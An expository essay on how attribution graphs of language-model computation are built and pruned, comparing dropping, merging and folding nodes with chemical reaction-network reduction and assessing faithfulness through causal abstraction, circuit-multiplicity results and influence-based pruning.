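# Criteria for simplifying neural circuit graphs without misrepresenting the computation

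## Attribution graphs, reaction networks and three ways to simplify a graph

An attribution graph maps how a language model produced one output. Its nodes are pieces of the model's internal activity on one prompt, and its weighted edges give the direct effect of one piece on another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside neural networks, use these graphs to find out why a model answered as it did. A complete graph is too large to read, so they leave most of it out and group many of the remaining nodes. The simplified graph may be easy to read but misrepresent the model's computation.

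Chemists have worked for decades on a similar problem, how to simplify reaction networks. A detailed model of a burning fuel can contain thousands of substances and reactions, and engineers who want to simulate an engine need a smaller model that still correctly predicts when the fuel ignites. Chemists have developed error limits, validity ranges and tests for such reductions. How much of this applies to attribution graphs depends on how closely they resemble reaction networks.

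### Features and transcoders

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer as a running sum. Each token position has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer adds to twice. First, an attention module adds information from other positions. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers at each position separately and adds the result.

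The neurons inside an MLP make poor nodes for a graph because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a wider network to express the MLP's computation in *features*, which are learned units that are active on few inputs and often match a concept people can name. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The tokens that contribute most to one of its features are "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all pieces of European surnames, mostly Polish.

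The network that Dunefsky and colleagues trained is a *transcoder*. It takes the same input $x$ as the MLP and imitates the MLP's output in two steps:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. A feature has an encoder vector (its row of $W_{enc}$), which determines how strongly it responds to the input, and a decoder vector (its column of $W_{dec}$), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training minimises the squared difference between the outputs of the transcoder and the MLP, plus a penalty on the activations, which keeps most features at zero. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features from one transcoder, shuffled among features from a rival method, without knowing which method each feature came from. They could interpret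 41 of the transcoder features, were unsure about eight and could not interpret one.

That is a good rate, but the features depend on the training procedure, so even a complete graph is only one of several possible descriptions of the model. For sparse autoencoders, a closely related method, Barez and colleagues report that retraining from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of the features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are effectively single neurons of the original MLP, and that these are common in the late layers of attribution graphs.

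An ordinary transcoder imitates the MLP of its own layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, work with a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. With $a^{\ell'}$ for the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

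Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths in the graph. Models often strengthen the same concept over many layers, and per-layer transcoders represent this as a chain of near-duplicate features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1. They also warn that if the underlying model really does build up the concept step by step, the shorter graph hides those steps.

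### The local replacement model

Replacing all the MLPs with transcoder reconstructions gives a *replacement model*, which is a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested one with 10 million features on an 18-layer research model. The two models gave the same most likely next token in 50% of cases, on prompts chosen because the original model completed them correctly but without great confidence.

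To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a closer copy of the model, the *local replacement model*. They run the underlying model on the prompt and record its activity. At each layer and position, they add back the difference between the MLP's true output and its reconstruction as a constant. These constants appear in the graph as *error nodes*, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones because the features don't account for them. Error nodes sometimes dominate a graph. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node, and they could not follow the refusal back to its origin.

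They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their recorded values. The attention patterns are the weights that set how much each position draws from each other position, and the denominators rescale the residual stream. Freezing them makes everything between one feature and the next linear, but the graph then shows only which information moved between positions, not why it moved. When Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced that answer to the tokens of option B but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

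The local replacement model exactly reproduces every activation and output of the underlying model on the one prompt it is built for. Error terms force this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

### Edges that add up

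The attribution graph describes the local replacement model. It has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes, and the outputs, which are candidate next tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount by which one unit of that activation raises the input of the target.

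A feature's incoming edges sum to its input, and the reason is short. Let $d_{s \to t}$ be the vector that one unit of $s$ delivers to the place where $t$ takes its input, along all direct routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention. Since those routes are linear, what arrives there is the sum of $a_s d_{s \to t}$ over all earlier nodes. The input $h_t$ of the feature is the dot product of this sum with its encoder vector $e_t$:

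$$h_t = e_t \cdot \sum_s a_s\, d_{s \to t} = \sum_s a_s\,(e_t \cdot d_{s \to t}) = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t} = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Tokens and error nodes are sources with an activation of one, and a transcoder with an encoder bias adds one more constant. If $h_t$ exceeds a threshold, the feature passes it on; otherwise the feature outputs zero. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) apply the same algorithm to the open Qwen-3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, and note that the edge values are exact only given the recorded attention patterns and normalisation. They ignore any effect that a feature has on either.

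In one example from *Circuit Tracing*, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The main paths start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through features that promote the first letter of each word, and meet in features that promote "DAG" as a whole. Three features are active on "Digital", for different spellings and contexts, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. *Circuit Tracing* treats such a group as a single node, called a supernode.

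A drawing that simple requires heavy pruning. In the largest transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained, an average of 88 out of 10 million features were active per token in the 18-layer model, and 235 out of 30 million in Haiku. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports fewer than 100 out of about a million on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. Even with so few active features, there can be many edges, because the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. A prompt of 20 tokens in Haiku would have about 4,700 feature nodes, which form 22 million ordered pairs. Edges run only from earlier layers to later ones and never backwards through the text, so roughly a quarter of those pairs, more than five million, are possible edges. Ameisen and colleagues also describe millions of edges even for short prompts. After their standard pruning,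 a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

### Reaction networks

A *reaction network* is a set of chemical species and the reactions between them, with equations for how the concentrations change. Gorban, Radulescu and Zinovyev (2010), in *Asymptotology of Chemical Reaction Networks*, define one by a list of species, a list of elementary reactions and a law for the speed of each reaction. One step in the burning of hydrogen will do as an example. A hydrogen atom meets an oxygen molecule, and they turn into a hydroxyl radical and an oxygen atom:

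$$\mathrm{H} + \mathrm{O_2} \to \mathrm{OH} + \mathrm{O}$$

Under mass action, the usual rate law, the reaction's rate is proportional to the product of the concentrations of the substances it consumes: $r_1 = k_1\, c_{\mathrm{H}}\, c_{\mathrm{O_2}}$. The constant $k_1$ depends on temperature. The reaction lowers the concentrations of H and O₂ at rate $r_1$ and raises those of OH and O at the same rate.

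A second reaction makes it a network. The oxygen atom can attack a hydrogen molecule, O + H₂ → OH + H, at the speed $r_2 = k_2\, c_{\mathrm{O}}\, c_{\mathrm{H_2}}$. The rate equations of the three reactive fragments become

$$\frac{dc_{\mathrm{H}}}{dt} = -r_1 + r_2, \qquad \frac{dc_{\mathrm{O}}}{dt} = r_1 - r_2, \qquad \frac{dc_{\mathrm{OH}}}{dt} = r_1 + r_2$$

Each reaction now feeds the other. The O from the first drives the second, and the H from the second drives the first.

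A reaction network most resembles an attribution graph when every reaction turns one species into one other. Gorban and colleagues draw such a network as a directed graph with species as nodes and reactions as edges. Each incoming edge contributes a constant times the amount of its source species, the same form as $a \cdot w$. But these contributions add up to a rate of change, whereas a feature's incoming edges add up to its value. A reaction also uses up its source species, and a reaction network can contain loops. An attribution graph has no loops and no time variable, and its weights hold for only one prompt.

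Chemists reduce their networks because the full ones take too much computation to run. *Skeletal mechanism generation for surrogate fuels using directed relation graph* (Niemeyer, Sung and Raju, 2010) starts from a scheme with 2,115 species and 8,157 reactions. It covers the n-alkanes from n-octane to n-hexadecane, straight-chain hydrocarbons that stand in for real transport fuels. Solving the rate equations involves a matrix of about 4.5 million entries, which describe how each species' rate of change depends on each concentration. In the worst case, computing time grows with the cube of the number of species, so halving the species would cut it by a factor of eight. The reactions also have timescales from nanoseconds to seconds, which makes the equations hard to solve at any size. An engine simulation has to repeat this calculation at many points in space.

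The chemist wants a smaller network that can be run in place of the large one, while the interpretability researcher has already run the model and wants a smaller graph to read. This difference strongly affects what "removing a node" means.

### Dropping, merging and folding

Most simplifications of a graph combine three operations, and four nodes are enough to show them. The numbers on the edges are contributions, $a \cdot w$:

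```
          3              6
     ┌────────▶ b ────────┐
     │                    ▼
     a                    d
     │                    ▲
     └────────▶ c ────────┘
          1              1
```

Node a has an activation of 2. Its weights are 1.5 to b and 0.5 to c, so b receives 3 and c receives 1. The weights into d are 2 from b and 1 from c, so d receives 6 + 1 = 7.

*Dropping* removes a node together with its edges. Without c, the graph is the chain a → b → d, and the edges into d add up to 6. In chemistry, Niemeyer and colleagues delete a species and every reaction it takes part in, which they call skeletal reduction.

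*Merging* replaces several nodes with one. If b and c become one node with an activation of 3 + 1 = 4, its edge to d must carry 7, which requires a weight of 1.75. That weight is correct only while the activations of b and c stay in a ratio of three to one. If they changed to 1 and 3, their sum would still be 4 and the merged graph would still give 7, but the true input to d would be 5. Chemists call this operation lumping, and Gorban and colleagues call its products "quasicomponents".

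*Folding* removes an intermediate node and adds its effect to the edges between its neighbours. Folding b creates a direct edge from a to d with a weight of 1.5 × 2 = 3 and a contribution of 6, so d still receives 7. This works as long as b stays active. Suppose b has a threshold of 1 and the activation of a falls to 0.5. The input of b is then 0.75, so b switches off and contributes nothing to d, but the folded edge still delivers 1.5. The closest analogue in chemistry is the quasi-steady-state approximation, which eliminates short-lived intermediates that are present only in very small amounts. A cross-layer transcoder already does some folding before anyone draws a graph, as we saw when the chain of Copenhagen features disappeared.

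### Two readings of dropping

Dropping looks like the simplest of these operations, yet researchers use the word for two quite different acts.

One way to simplify the graph is to drop node c from the account and keep every other node at its recorded value. Node d is still 7, but the graph now explains only 6 of it, and the remaining 1 counts as unexplained. *Circuit Tracing* prunes graphs this way and adds the pruned nodes to the error when it scores the result. Dropping c from the account doesn't change the model or test what would happen without c.

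The other method is dropping by ablation. *Ablation* means replacing a component's activity with another value to see what changes. Here the researcher sets c to zero and recomputes everything after it, and d then receives 6.

The two readings differ once thresholds matter, though in this example c seems to count for one seventh under both. A node that explains little of a feature's input can still determine whether the feature is active. Let d be a feature with a threshold of 6.5. If c is only left out of the explanation, d stays active with an input of 7, 86% of which is explained. Ablating c lowers d's input to 6, which is below the threshold, so d switches off and so does everything that depends on it.

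The result of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this kind of analysis, lists the three common choices. Zero ablation sets the component's activity to zero, mean ablation sets it to the component's average over many inputs, and resampling ablation sets it to the component's value on some other input. If c averages 0.8 and was 3 on the other input, d receives 6 under zero ablation, 6.8 under mean ablation and 9 under resampling ablation, and only zero ablation switches d off.

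Chemists have little use for dropping from the account, because keeping the recorded values of the remaining species saves no computing time. Niemeyer and colleagues instead remove species, simulate the ignition again with those that remain, and compare the ignition delay with that of the full scheme. The effects can be drastic. In the hydrogen example above, the oxygen atom takes part in both reactions, so removing it removes both, and the mixture never reacts.

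An experiment by Hanna and Ameisen illustrates how much the recomputing can matter in language models. Qwen-3 models complete the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the next word will be "accountant", and the researchers found features for that planned word. Setting these features to zero made the correct "an" less likely. The effect was much weaker when they repeated the intervention with all other features held at their recorded values, so that the planned-word features could affect the output only directly. Evidently, part of their effect depended on changes in later features.

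## What a simplified graph should preserve

Whether omitting a node misrepresents the model depends on what the graph is meant to preserve. Researchers look for at least four things: the model's output on one prompt, its output over a set of prompts, the values of its internal variables, and its response to interventions, which are changes someone makes to part of the model. A simplified graph can preserve one of these without preserving the others.

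### Four targets on four nodes

The four-node graph from the previous section is enough to show this. Without thresholds, its equations are b = 1.5a, c = 0.5a and d = 2b + c. Let d be the output and let each value of a stand for a different prompt. There are several ways to remove c and still get the right output at a = 2:

| | d at a = 2 | d at a = 4 | b at a = 2 | d at a = 2, with b set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
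| Full graph | 7 | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| Replace c's contribution with a constant 1 | 7 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Drop c, strengthen a → b to 1.75 | 7 | 14 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Drop c, strengthen b → d to 7/3 | 7 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Fold c into a new edge a → d of 0.5 | 7 | 14 | 3 | 1 |

The constant works for only one prompt. When a = 4, c should contribute 2, so the computed value of d is 1 too low. The error terms in the local replacement model are also constants that work for only one prompt.

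Strengthening the edge from a to b makes up for the missing node c on every prompt, but gives b the wrong value. Strengthening the edge from b to d instead makes up for c and keeps b correct. Every remaining node then has the same value as in the full graph on every prompt, but the simplified graph wrongly shows c's contribution as coming from b. Comparing values across prompts can't reveal this mistake, because c is always a third of b. Setting b to zero reveals it, because c still delivers 1 to d in the full graph, while the simplified graph loses that contribution.

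Folding is the only simplification that passes in every column. The targets aren't strictly ordered from easier to harder, because the graph with the constant responds correctly to an ablation of b on its own prompt but fails on the next prompt without any ablation.

Most circuit research measures *faithfulness*, which is how closely the simplified graph reproduces the model's output when everything outside the graph is ablated. This tests outputs, as comparing ignition delays does in chemistry. *Mechanistic faithfulness*, which corresponds to the last column, is how well the graph predicts what happens inside the model when parts of it change.

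### Intervening and mapping in either order

The theory of *causal abstraction* defines the last column exactly. It describes both the full system and the simplified one as causal models. A causal model is a list of variables, each with a function that computes its value from other variables. The basic intervention replaces one of these functions with a fixed value.

Rubenstein and colleagues stated the core condition in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). It needs two maps. One, τ, translates states of the detailed model L into states of the simple model H. The other, ω, translates interventions on L into interventions on H. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

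$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}) \quad \text{for every allowed intervention } i$$

If we intervene on the detailed model, run it and translate the result into the simple model's terms, we must get the same answer as when we translate the intervention first and then run the simple model.

For the folded graph, τ deletes c. Setting b to 0 in the full graph at a = 2 gives a = 2, b = 0, c = 1, d = 1, and deleting c leaves (a, b, d) = (2, 0, 1). The folded graph also gives (2, 0, 1), but the graph with the strengthened b → d edge gives (2, 0, 0). An intervention on c has no translation in either graph, so the condition doesn't cover it. The list of allowed interventions is part of the criterion, so two people with different lists can disagree about the same graph without either making a mistake.

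Beckers and Halpern proposed stricter versions in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). Of these, *constructive abstraction* is closest to how people draw graphs. Each high-level variable corresponds to a group of low-level variables that doesn't overlap with any other group, and some low-level variables may belong to no group. In an attribution graph, the groups would be supernodes and the ungrouped variables would be the nodes that the analyst removed. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes, low-level values that map to the same high-level value become indistinguishable. They must therefore have the same effects. Merging b and c into their sum breaks this rule because, as we saw, the same sum can occur with different values of d. Chemists have an algebraic condition for when such a merger works.

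Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate constructive abstraction with a small network that they wired by hand. It receives two pairs of symbols and decides whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that both match or both differ. A natural algorithm has three steps: check the first pair, check the second, compare the two answers. In the network, two neurons handle the first pair by computing

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

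Neurons h₁ and h₂ are both zero if the symbols in the first pair match, and exactly one is positive if they differ. The algorithm's variable "the first pair matches" therefore corresponds to the group {h₁, h₂} and is true when h₁ = h₂. Another two neurons do the same for the second pair. The four neurons in the next layer don't correspond to anything in the algorithm.

Researchers test such a correspondence with *interchange interventions*. They run the network on one input, replace the values of a group of neurons with the values those neurons take on another input, and let the rest of the computation continue. They do the same to the matching variable in the algorithm. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of cases in which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's.

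That accuracy is one way to grade an imperfect match. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, instead allow a discrepancy of up to α, measured with a distance that the researcher chooses. In its worst-case form the error is

$$\alpha = \max_i \; \mathrm{dist}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)),\; \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})\big)$$

An error limit means little without the range of interventions it covers, as the graph with the strengthened b → d edge shows. If we set b to β at a = 2, the full graph gives d = 2β + 1 and the simplified one gives 7β/3, so the error is |1 − β/3|. α is then 1 if β ranges from 0 to 3, but 3 if β ranges from 0 to 12. Interchange accuracy is an average over sampled pairs, so it can be high even if the algorithm fails on every input of some rare kind.

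Researchers can't use any of these definitions to decide which abstraction to prefer. Rubenstein and colleagues offered no criterion for choosing among exact transformations and left the trade-off between accuracy and complexity to later work.

### Maps that do the work themselves

Trained networks rarely store a variable in its own set of neurons. Researchers therefore use an invertible function, called an alignment map, to re-express a layer's activations in new coordinates, and do the swaps there. Distributed alignment search, the standard method, trains the map so that swaps produce the output the algorithm predicts. The map is usually a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that.

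Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the criterion becomes trivial if the maps are unrestricted, because any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves it. The main assumptions are mild: different inputs lead to different hidden states, every layer can produce every output, and the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. Roughly, if a hidden state still identifies the whole input, a complicated enough map can itself compute the algorithm's variable and then choose a hidden state that leads to the required output.

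Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments on *indirect object identification*, the task of completing a sentence such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". They aligned a simple algorithm for this task with Pythia, a family of small open language models. With an eight-layer network as the map, interchange accuracy was nearly perfect at every stage of the 410-million-parameter model's training, including the start, when its weights were random. The model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

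One reply is to test the map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy on the test sentences was low. This weakens their result as an argument against causal abstraction in practice, but it also makes a high score on familiar inputs weak evidence that a map is right.

In a different reply, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and are inclined to say that the network does implement the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map gives real control over the output. But they say an arbitrary map may lack explanatory value, which for them depends on predicting behaviour on new inputs. Their example is a variant of the pair-matching system in which one part checks the first pair, a second part computes the final answer directly from all four symbols, and the output copies the second part. Overwriting the first part doesn't change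 the output. Yet an invertible relabelling turns this system into the three-step algorithm, provided that an "intervention" may rewrite several functions at once. I think they successfully defend the definition but concede the point that matters most for a simplified graph, which is that passing the test doesn't show that the model works as drawn.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that allowing only linear maps isn't safe either. They imagine a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, and add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A linear map can still combine the neuron's direction with the direction that controls the verb, so that swapping "man" for "woman" along the combined direction yields a plural verb. The model then falsely appears to have a rule linking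 gender to number.

A less artificial case comes from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B adding two-digit numbers. Rotations had failed to locate a variable for carrying the one, but a slightly more flexible linear map located a two-dimensional subspace that controlled the tens digit as predicted. Removing this subspace lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.1%. This isn't conclusive, because models can compensate for ablations, but it is strong evidence that the subspace can steer the addition without normally taking part in it.

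Attribution graphs seem less exposed to this problem, because transcoders learn to reproduce the MLPs rather than match a hypothesised algorithm. But they can still have it, since an analyst chooses the supernodes after seeing the graph. *Parasite Features* suggests that unsupervised methods might also merge a direction that only detects something with one that affects the output.

### Earlier tests and what followed

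Circuit researchers were testing their graphs before these disputes. They use *circuit* to mean a subset of a model's components and connections that is supposed to carry out one behaviour. The components are often attention heads, the parallel units in an attention module.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) treats an interpretation as a claim about which activations can be replaced with activations from other inputs without changing the behaviour. The method makes every replacement the claim permits and checks, using only the model's output, whether the behaviour stays the same. For example, if nodes b and c both feed into d and the claim is that only b matters for d, then c may take its value from any other input. Redwood Research applied the method to a small language model that continues repeated sequences and to a model that checks whether brackets balance.

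*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduces statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is free of superfluous parts. The paper applies them to six published circuits. The synthetic circuits, which researchers had built into models by hand, matched these criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. In two of the circuits, removing 20% of the edges had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

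*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) later expressed causal scrubbing, circuit analysis and several other techniques in the common language of causal abstraction. More recent studies examine whether a circuit stays the same across datasets, search methods and retrained models, because different circuits can pass all the same tests.

### Many circuits that pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the competing explanations for networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret each subnetwork's neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations, or 45,543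 in total.

Méloux and colleagues started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables with perfect interchange accuracy. They found 159 matches, with some for each algorithm, so even a criterion based on interventions did not rule out either algorithm.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

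At least one language model also allows alternatives, although language models might generally allow fewer than these toy networks do. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two subgraphs of a language model that both perform indirect object identification perfectly but share only 4.1% of their combined parts. The paper argues that much circuit discovery has assumed a unique or nearly unique mechanism for each behaviour.

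How much this matters depends on what the graph is for. To predict or control the output, any circuit that does so reliably is enough. Méloux and colleagues mention classical mechanics, where two formulations assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions. But a claim that the model reaches its answer through these features and not others needs more evidence than a passing score. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation either, so choosing the smallest circuit won't settle the question. It is more useful to find an intervention for which the rival graphs predict different results and try it on the model.

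### Circuit Condensation: a smaller circuit in a changed model

All the methods so far leave the model's weights alone. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, retrains the model until a much smaller circuit is enough. The procedure starts with all connections between attention heads and MLPs open, and adds a small set of trainable weights called an adapter. Each round has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each open edge matters to the behaviour.
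2. Close the weakest 30%. A closed edge carries its value from a matched prompt with a different correct answer.
3. Train the adapter so that the model's output through the remaining edges matches that of the original model.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task has fallen by no more than five percentage points and the model's perplexity (its error at predicting ordinary text) has risen by no more than 5%. Otherwise undo it and try a smaller cut.

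Senthil Kumar tried this on four behaviours in eight models. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the resulting circuit was smaller than the one the strongest standard method found in the unchanged model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same search without retraining gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32, so the gain comes from retraining the model.

Small circuits can be checked much more thoroughly. Nineteen circuits were small enough to test every subset of their edges, and eleven of those contained no smaller circuit that worked. A 400-edge circuit has 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets, so testing them all is impossible.

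There is a fair case that the condensed circuit describes the original model's computation. The two gave the same answer on a median of 96.5% of test examples. The circuit kept edges that the standard method also ranked highly in the original model. In 10 of the 11 cases where a comparison was possible, it predicted the original model's mistakes better than an unretrained circuit of the same size did.

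Most of this evidence concerns outputs, which the training also optimises. The risk is that a simplified graph can produce the right outputs with wrong intermediate values. In the four-node graph, dropping c and strengthening a → b is a small example of condensation that keeps the output right on every prompt but gives b the wrong value.

For indirect object identification, there is some evidence about the internal computation. An earlier analysis of GPT-2 small had assigned roles to 26 attention heads. The condensed circuit contained 24 heads, including 17 of those 26. It dropped three of the eight backup heads, which mainly take over when the primary ones are ablated, so it leaves out part of how the original model responds to damage. Senthil Kumar also swapped an internal variable of the published algorithm and counted how often the answer flipped as the algorithm predicts. The answer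 flipped as predicted in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, 73.5% in a comparable circuit without retraining, and 64.5% in the unmodified model.

I read that last comparison as a warning against using the condensed circuit to predict how the original model responds to this swap. The circuit follows the textbook algorithm more closely than the original does, so such predictions would be overconfident. Senthil Kumar acknowledges that the circuit describes the adapted model and matches the original closely but not necessarily exactly. It is a good hypothesis about the original model, but it still needs to be tested by intervening on the original weights.

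### Fixing a narrow condition first

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with single nerve cells, and one of their solutions is to require a simplified model to hold only in some conditions. A detailed model of a neuron in the rat cortex has thousands of parameters for its shape and electrical properties. A simplification that must hold in all conditions can be nearly as hard to understand as the original. One attempt needed an eight-layer neural network to imitate a single cell.

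A more recent project fixed one condition, the passive touch of a whisker in an anaesthetised rat. The researchers grouped the cell's inputs by how recently they had arrived, how far from the cell body they were, and whether they excited or inhibited the cell. They then fitted a weight for each group. The reduced model adds up the weighted inputs, subtracts a penalty if the cell has just fired, and converts the result into a probability of firing:

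$$P(\text{spike}) = g\Big(\sum_{s} w_{\text{space}}(s)\, w_{\text{time}}(s) - \text{penalty}\Big)$$

Here s runs over the active inputs, the two weights depend on an input's distance and timing, and g is a nonlinear function. The reduced model predicted the detailed model's spikes with 97% accuracy. This figure should be compared with the accuracy of a model that always predicts silence, which would also be high if spikes are rare. The same form worked for seven model neurons with very different shapes and electrical properties, so it describes what the cells compute under this condition, but we can't use it to identify which of the seven mechanisms produced the result. When a rat actively moves its whiskers, the reduced model needs additional features.

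Starting narrow also makes sense for language models, because a small graph is more likely to be right about a few kinds of prompt than about all of them. A single prompt is too narrow, however, because even a constant can reproduce one output. For the sentence about the person who handles financial records, the graph might reasonably be required to hold for descriptions of professions that end just before "a" or "an", with interventions limited to feature values that occur on such sentences.

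## How attribution graphs are pruned today

To prune an attribution graph, researchers score its nodes and choose a cutoff. Ameisen and colleagues score a node by its *influence*, its share of the total strength of all paths to the output, and keep the top nodes that together hold about 80% of the total influence. They remove the rest from the graph without rerunning the model. Later pipelines have changed the scoring, the cutoff or both.

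### Influence step by step

We can reuse the four-node graph as an example, adding an error node e that contributes −1 to d. Here a is a token, b and c are features, and d is the only output.

```
          3              6
     ┌────────▶ b ────────┐
     │                    ▼    −1
     a                    d ◀──────── e
     │                    ▲
     └────────▶ c ────────┘
          1              1
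```

The input of d is now 6 + 1 − 1 = 6. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Take the absolute value of every edge. The edges into d become 6, 1 and 1.
2. Divide each edge by the total input of its target, so that the inputs of every node sum to 1. Node d gets 0.75 from b, 0.125 from c and 0.125 from e. Nodes b and c get all their input from a, so those two edges become 1. The results form a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source.
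3. Multiply the edges along each path to get its strength, and add up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes. Chemists have a similar path-product rule for ranking species.
4. Rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones until they hold 80% of the total.
5. Score each edge between the surviving nodes by its normalised weight times the influence of its target, and keep the top edges until they hold 98% of the total.

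Step 3 needs only one matrix inversion. The entries of A² are the summed strengths of all two-edge paths, those of A³ cover three-edge paths, and so on. The *influence matrix* is the sum of them all:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The second equality holds because $(I-A)(I + A + \cdots + A^n) = I - A^{n+1}$, and $A^{n+1}$ is zero once n is at least the length of the longest path. An attribution graph has no loops, so there is always a longest path.

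The row of B for d gives every other node's influence on d. If there are several candidate outputs, Ameisen and colleagues average the rows for those outputs, weighting each row by its output's probability.

| Node | Influence on d | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.875 | 47% |
| b | 0.75 | 87% |
| c | 0.125 | 93% |
| e | 0.125 | 100% |

A cut at 0.8 keeps the output and the nodes a and b, the smallest set that reaches 80%. The published pseudocode stops just before the total passes 0.8, which would drop b. The two rules differ by only one node, even in a graph with thousands. The graph is now the chain a → b → d. Step 5 normalises the weights again, so both edges get a score of 1 and survive.

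In real graphs, the default settings typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Keeping a tenth of the nodes leaves about a hundredth of the pairs of nodes, so the edge cut probably removes around four fifths of the edges that remain after the node cut.

Influence is easier to understand as a probability. The normalised weights into each node sum to 1, so we can treat them as the probabilities of stepping back to each of its sources. A random walk starts at the output and steps back this way until it reaches a token or an error node. A node's influence is the probability that the walk passes through it. The influences in the table add up to 1.875, which is the average number of steps in the walk.

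The 80% is a share of the total influence, which counts a path once for every node it passes through, so it isn't a share of the output. Nodes a and b hold 87% of the total influence, but the path through them carries only 75% of the walks. Taking absolute values also hides whether an effect is positive or negative. Nodes c and e get the same score, although c raises d and e lowers it.

Still, influence is a better guide than two simpler measures. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts and measured how much the output changed. Influence predicted the size of the change best, followed by the feature's direct edge to the output and then its activation.

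### Replacement and completeness

Two scores describe how much of a graph is free of error nodes. The *replacement score* is the total influence of the tokens, or the probability that the walk ends at a token rather than an error node. The *completeness score* is the share of steps that don't land on an error node. In symbols,

$$R = \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{tokens}} I_s, \qquad C = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - \varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

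where $I$ is influence, $t$ runs over the features and outputs, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of t's normalised input that comes from error nodes. An output counts with its probability, which is 1 in the example. The unpruned graph has R = 0.875 and C = 1.75/1.875 = 0.93.

When Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph, they treat the dropped nodes as errors. With c dropped, a quarter of the walks end in an error after one step, and the other three quarters reach a in two steps. R falls to 0.75 and C to 1.5/1.75 ≈ 0.86.

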